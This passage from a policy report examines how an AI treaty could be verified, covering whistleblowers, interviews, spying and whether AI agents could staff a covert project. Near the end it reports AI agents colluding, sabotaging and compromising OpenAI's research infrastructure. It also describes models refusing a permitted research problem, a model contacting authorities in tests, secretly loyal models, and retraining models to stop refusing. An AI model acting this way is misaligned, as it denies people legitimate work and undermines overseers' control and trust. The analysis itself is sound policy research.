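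Under an AI agreement, inspectors would have to be careful about presuming guilt when researchers refused to speak in private. They would also have to decide who else could be in the room. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. That could protect the researcher from foreign officials, but it would also mean that the researcher was again speaking in front of a minder from their own government.

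### Intelligence without permission

Intelligence agencies can recruit spies, intercept messages and break into computers without the other government's cooperation. Scher adds that financial records could reveal hiring or chip rentals. Agents could also catch researchers willing to join a covert project by posing as recruiters for one. If researchers knew about such stings, a real project would have more trouble recruiting, because candidates couldn't tell a genuine offer from a trap.

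Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on countries with stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has its own reasons to catch the other cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes that sharing as voluntary, informal and inconsistent. Other countries would also find it hard to check what an agency told them, and the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons gives them good reason to want to check.

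It is unclear how reliable intelligence is, partly because agencies hide what they can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), on the search for hidden data centers, finds that public information is a poor guide to what agencies could achieve by combining all their methods.

Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important. As AI makes satellite images and intercepted messages easier to analyze, every major power will have good technical intelligence, but a well-placed source will still offer an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. AI will also make it easier to fake communications in bulk. If a government hid each important phone call among ten invented ones, an agency that intercepted them all might still need someone inside to say which was real. And as people lose trust in electronic messages, meeting in person will become more valuable.

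Worry about where AI is heading may also give AI researchers an unusual reason to talk. Mulligan writes that it leaves many potential sources with mixed feelings about their work. An appeal to help the United States beat China might mean little to them, but they might help someone they trusted to develop AI carefully.

The same article gives reasons why recruiting AI researchers may be hard. AI can search huge amounts of camera footage and travel records for signs of a secret meeting, which used to take large surveillance teams. It can also help a swindler invent a convincing secret project, with fake colleagues and documents, and sell the story to an intelligence agency. Many intelligence officers know too little about AI to recognize a valuable detail. Mulligan also concedes that human sources will lose value overall if fewer people have access to secrets. The article is about what agencies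 should do and has no data on how often they succeed, so it makes a better case for trying to recruit AI researchers than for expecting good results.

### Large teams and small loyal ones

All three methods work best when many people know about the project, some of them doubt that it is safe, and they still have contact with the outside world. A large staff gives inspectors and spies more people to approach, and staff who doubt the project's safety have a reason to talk. A closed city or a travel ban removes much of their opportunity to do so.

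Suppose whistleblower programs, interviews and spying together triple each member's yearly chance of exposing the project. The table uses the earlier team sizes and the invented rate of one in a thousand, plus a rate of one in 100,000 for a small team of loyal, closely watched people.

| Team | First-year risk without these methods | First-year risk with them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leading team of 560 | 43% | 81% |
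| Follower team of 155 | 14% | 37% |
| Follower team of 155, loyal and closely watched | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Tripling the watched team's risk would achieve very little, because even over ten years it would rise only from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. A loyal team wouldn't use a whistleblower channel, and its government wouldn't offer its members for interviews. Outsiders could still intercept messages and break into computers, since neither depends on disloyalty. They could also approach the suppliers and construction crews, whom the government would probably have vetted less carefully.

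Loyalty also depends partly on recruitment. Most people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build would refuse to join, so the staff might have fewer doubts than AI researchers in general. Some could still change their minds if the models began to behave dangerously or if they learned that the rival they were racing had kept to the agreement.

More time would help outsiders against all but the most loyal teams. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together. The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. It attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of chips rather than of researchers.

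The group thinks that a covert project as large as the one in its scenario would very likely be discovered. It expects that by 2040, better lie detectors and better monitoring of AI will let both countries rule out such a project. But its members disagreed about covert projects, and it has called for more research on them. If a project needed ten years, an ordinary follower team of 155 would have a 79 percent risk of exposure in that time, even without the additional methods.

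### What monitoring costs researchers

Nearly everyone these methods affected would be innocent. If inspectors monitored all 25,677 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference to find a follower team's 43 researchers, they would watch about 600 people for each one they were looking for. Scher's proposals include interviews with people close to researchers, monitoring software on work devices, and secure workplaces that ban personal phones. Someone who had moved into medical imaging might have to answer foreign inspectors' questions for years because of a former job.

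Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to expand surveillance. A list of everyone able to build frontier AI would help inspectors, but it could also help a government choose whose passports to confiscate. In the United States, monitoring could affect researchers of Chinese origin most, many of whom already feel that the government profiles them.

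The methods vary widely in how intrusive they are. Employees with nothing to report don't have to do anything for a whistleblower channel, and Scher considers it minimally invasive. Regular visits to inspectors take up employees' time, but the inspectors are limited to agreed questions. Searches of homes and computers are far more intrusive, and Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve them. Intelligence agencies wouldn't seek that approval before reading a foreign researcher's messages, and the researcher would probably never find out.

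## Whether AI systems can replace the staff

Whistleblower offices, interviews and spies all rely on a project's staff for information, and a secret project would need fewer staff if AI agents did its research. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, writing programs, running them and using the results to decide what to do next. If a few people could direct enough agents to build a frontier model, the first premise of the staffing argument would be false, and the project would have less trouble with recruitment, loyalty and leaks.

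### Agents that design experiments

Agents that only wrote code would still need researchers to tell them which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can make that choice, using eight unpublished problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model, which stayed the same throughout, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of the 24 recruited human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

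Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient with computing as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including pay. The margin of error for the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and the average covers only seven problems because Opus 5.5 refused to work on the eighth. However, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

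The test was easier than running a laboratory because somebody else had chosen each problem and written a program to score the answers. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring from an older model on four of the problems, its efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The strongest human experts repeated experiments to check that an improvement wasn't noise, but another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely did. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. The human submissions didn't either, so this may mostly reflect how little anyone can invent in 40 hours on one chip.

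Models seem weaker at choosing the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 77 percent for another researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that models had written from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This weakness matters less to a project that is following the leaders, since they have already chosen most of its problems.

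### One researcher and a famous theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, while one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them which part to finish next. The agents' first attempts had failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed a proof. Peng and collaborators at Columbia University designed the platform.

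By November, Anthropic no longer needed the platform or the researcher's steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's staff had given the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results from the September proof.

This is the closest thing so far to a large technical project with almost no staff, but it had two advantages. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995, and a program could check each step immediately. An AI project following a leader shares the first advantage, but no AI project has the second, since only a large and expensive training run can show whether a method works at full scale. The count of one researcher also leaves out everyone who built the model and the computer systems that the agents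 ran on.

### What the laboratories report

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems as of May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In March the company asked 130 research staff how much AI had raised their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. With a fourfold gain, 125 people could do the work of 500. If the 60 data center technicians among those 500 gained nothing from agents, the project would need 170 people.

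OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives later figures, in which OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

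The laboratories have kept hiring all the same. Anthropic's total staff has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. DeepSeek's credits are better evidence because they exclude sales staff, and the part of its list of researchers and engineers counted earlier doubled between V3.2 and V4.1-Flash. Any cuts seem to start with the most junior jobs. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, and human internships there are likely to be scarce, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*

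A covert project might need only a small team even though AI companies' staffs are growing. A company in a race uses AI agents to go faster, and each researcher who can direct them becomes more worth hiring. If a covert project's competitors had all stopped, it could use agents to keep its old speed with fewer people.

### The jobs that remain

A secret AI project would still need people to set its research direction. Anthropic asked its models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. A project would therefore gain a good deal from people with excellent judgment.

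A covert project would also need people to check the AI systems' work. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck as agents write more of it. A hurried project could skip some review, but that would be dangerous. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while staff tightened security. A covert project would need similar specialists to guard against its own agents, and it couldn't ask outsiders for help.

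Data-center crews and the project's leaders would remain too, as Baker and colleagues pointed out.

### From 500 people to 50

Suppose a project of 500 has 215 researchers, 60 data-center technicians and 225 other staff, and agents let it shrink to 50 people, with 20 researchers, 20 technicians and 10 others. By the earlier estimate, 20 technicians are just enough to fill four posts day and night. The agents have to do the work of the other 450 people. If an agent does as much in a day as a person, that takes nine agent workdays for each human workday, about three times OpenAI's ratio in August.

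The table uses the acceptance rate at Los Alamos and the invented leak rate of one in a thousand per person each year.

| | 500 people | 50 people with agents | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researchers to recruit | 215 | 20 | −91% |
| Researchers to approach | 473 | 44 | −91% |
| Risk of exposure in the first year | 39% | 5% | −88% |
| Data-center technicians | 60 | 20 | −67% |
| Share of researchers lost when one leaves | 0.5% | 5% | Ten times higher |

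Vetting, housing and surveillance would also cost roughly a tenth as much. But finding the right researchers wouldn't become ten times easier, because AI agents would take over the jobs a state could fill most easily and leave those that need the best judgment. David Luan guessed that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to direct frontier research. Twenty researchers would be more than an eighth of them, and a larger share of those who would pass vetting and agree to join.

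The gain in secrecy is also smaller than the table suggests, because a large project can hide its aim from most of its staff. In the earlier example, a team of 500 in which only 30 people knew the aim had a 7 percent risk in the first year. The team of 50 has a 5 percent risk if everybody knows, and 3 percent if the technicians don't. The smaller team avoids the delays that compartments cause, but each of its 20 researchers would understand much more of the project, so a single spy or defector could give away nearly all of it.

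The small team would also depend on chips to run its agents. In August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100, $600 a day would rent about ten chips around the clock, and $7,000 would rent about 117. Twenty such researchers would therefore need between 200 and 2,300 chips, not counting those needed for experiments. The true number is probably lower, because list prices include the developer's profit. But Scher and colleagues weren't sure that intelligence services would miss a site with 1,000 chips, so replacing staff with agents could make a project easier to find through its hardware.

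### Where the agents would come from

If a covert project rented its agents from a company, the company could see what they were doing and could cut off access, either by choice or on a government's order. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A state would want its own copy of a model. It could get one from a domestic developer, use a published open-weight model, or steal one. Scher doubts that companies' security would hold against a well-resourced state.

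Open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. If they were equally far behind in research, and efficiency kept doubling every three months, the best open-weight model would be about a quarter as efficient as the best closed one. It would score roughly 0.6 on TasteVal, which means it would be a little over half as efficient as the best human expert. A project limited to open-weight models would need more human researchers, or more time, than one that started with a leading developer's model.

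Scher suggests stopping developers from training any model that can do AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 percent of the training data and requiring low scores on tests of research skill. Such rules couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded, so the date of an agreement matters a great deal.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Automation would weaken the three layers of verification that Baker and colleagues base on AI's large workforce. It could also remove a check on people who try to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that such people have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers and officials can refuse, delay or warn somebody. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed only the leader, the leader would no longer need their cooperation.

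A covert AI project depends on people's cooperation, as a coup does. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos and Vladimir Pasechnik defected because they objected to the work. An obedient AI agent would not leave or defect. If agents replaced all but 20 of the researchers, those 20 could still object, but the project could choose them from a much larger pool and take only the most loyal.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that whoever trains a model could give it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person or group. A government that used a stolen or foreign model in a covert project could not be sure whose interests the AI agents served, and it would need experts to examine them.

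### AI systems as informants

Agents leave better records than people do. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's theorem claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a single database, and a monitoring program reviewed each action. A hacker or defector who copied a secret project's database would have a fuller account of the work than any researcher could give from memory. The project could keep fewer records, but its agents might then lose track of one another's work, as they did in Anthropic's first attempts at the proof.

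Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. Inspectors could screen everything that models do on declared chips for signs of banned research, and use other AI systems to review a developer's code. These methods don't cover chips that inspectors don't know about, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

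Developers could also train models to refuse banned research. Refusals can already interfere with ordinary work. For example, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the TasteVal problems. But Scher considers current methods of this kind unreliable, and a state with its own copy of a model could try to train it to stop refusing.

A model might even report the project. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that accompanied its release, describes tests in which the model had access to email and instructions to act boldly. The model sometimes contacted the authorities about serious wrongdoing that the testers had invented. A model in a data center with no outside connection could not send such a message. If a message did get out, inspectors would have to work out whether the model had seen a real violation or a test.
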